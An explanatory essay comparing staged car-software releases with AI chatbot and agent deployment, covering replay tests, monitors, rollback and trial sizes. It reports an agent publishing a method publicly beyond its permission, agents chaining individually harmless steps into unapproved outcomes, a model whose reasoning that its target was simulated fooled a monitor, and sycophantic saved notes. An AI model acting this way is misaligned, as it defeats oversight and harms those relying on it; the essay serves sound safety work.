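Silent running is easiest for a chatbot. The company can send a user's message to both versions and show only the old version's answer. On a car with little spare computing capacity, a trial can slow the old version, but a chatbot's new version can run on separate computers to avoid this.

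The comparison becomes less reliable with the user's next message. If the new version would have asked a question, the log doesn't contain the user's reply to it, just as the silent log of the lane change didn't show how the other driver would have reacted.

OpenAI uses a related method that replays past conversations, with privacy protections, through a new model before release. According to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026), OpenAI says this improved its estimates of how often models would misbehave after release. It also made models less likely to recognise they were being tested, which would help with the problem Anthropic met in its simulation.

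An old agent's log becomes unreliable for testing a new agent after one step. Suppose the old agent repairs a program by editing one file, and the new agent would have edited another. The log shows whether the old agent's repair worked, but the new agent needs the result of its own edit before it can continue. The team can get that result by letting the new agent work on a copy of the files. If the task involves emailing a colleague, the team has to simulate the colleague's answer, and the test is only as realistic as the simulation. OpenAI's replay method simulates the agent's use of software tools for the same reason.

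### Limits without a safe distance

The guard in a car can calculate a stopping distance from the car's measured speed and known braking strength. There is no similar formula for deciding whether an agent should email a list of customers to an outside address, which might be the task itself or a leak. A company can make the agent ask for approval first, but people who receive hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

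Checking actions individually isn't enough either. OpenAI found that its long-running agent could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something the company would not have approved. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the entire sequence and can pause the work until the user has checked it.

A monitor that relies on the agent's own explanations has the same weakness as a path checker that shares the driving model's perception. When Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents, one type missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. Another type, which blocks actions while the agent is working, reliably caught such behaviour. A team should give at least one monitor evidence that the agent didn't write, such as a record of network connections.

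Carmakers also have the advantage of a defined operating domain. A company can limit an agent to sorting invoices, but people bring almost any subject to a general chatbot, and their habits change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. A test suite based on the previous year's conversations would have contained too few requests for such advice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety cases for AI models are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

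### Stopping and undoing

The great advantage of running software on the company's own computers is that the company can control it centrally. A car at 90 km/h travels 875 metres in 35 seconds, so its guards have to be on board. A chatbot might finish a few more answers in that time, and a missing answer rarely hurts anyone. The company loses this control if it publishes a model for download, because it can't recall the copies.

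Stopping an agent needs more care. If an agent is moving records to a new database, stopping it after it deletes the old records but before it saves the new ones causes data loss. The trial should require the agent to save and check the new records before it deletes anything.

Rollback restores the old model, but it doesn't retrieve a sent email or restore a deleted file. OpenAI's long-running agent once found a faster way to train a small model and published it on a public website, though it had permission to post its results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in a programming contest had already seen it and used the method, and six later record entries cited it. The agent revealed only a training method, but it could have revealed a password in the same way.

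*Governed Capability Evolution* points out that the usual release methods for web services assume the software keeps no information from one request to the next. The study's simulated robot arm did, and rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where its behaviour had drifted after an upgrade. A chatbot with a memory could have a similar problem. If a sycophantic version saves a note that the user's business plan is excellent, the old version may read that note after the rollback. The team should label each saved note with the model version that wrote it, so that it can remove the withdrawn version's notes.

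For an agent, the team can also make actions reversible during the trial. The team could delay outgoing emails by ten minutes and move deleted files to a folder that the agent can't empty. Payments and public posts should need a person's approval, because the company may be unable to reverse them.

### Large samples and rare misuse

A popular chatbot produces data far faster than a vehicle fleet. Suppose a company gives an update to 5 million of its 500 million weekly users, each of whom has five conversations a week. The trial then covers 25 million conversations a week, and the other users serve as a very large control group. By the calculation used for crashes, the team can detect a doubling in a fault's frequency once the trial covers enough conversations that about 11.4 cases would be expected at the old rate.

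| Old frequency of the fault | Conversations needed with the new version | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 11,400 | 5 minutes |
| One in 1 million | 11.4 million | 3 days |
| One in 100 million | 1.14 billion | 46 weeks |

In practice, even a trial for common faults should last at least a week, as each stage of a vehicle release does. The fault in the last row might be a model giving someone serious help with a weapon. If the rate had doubled, about 23 such cases would occur during the 46-week wait for a result, and a single one could hurt far more people than a car crash.

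The team may not know when someone has misused a model. A crash leaves damage and often a police report, but a person who misuses a chatbot has reason to hide it. That person can also open new accounts until one gets the version with weaker safeguards, so random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. For this kind of harm, the company needs to have testers try to misuse the model before the trial begins, and it should keep the same filters in both groups.
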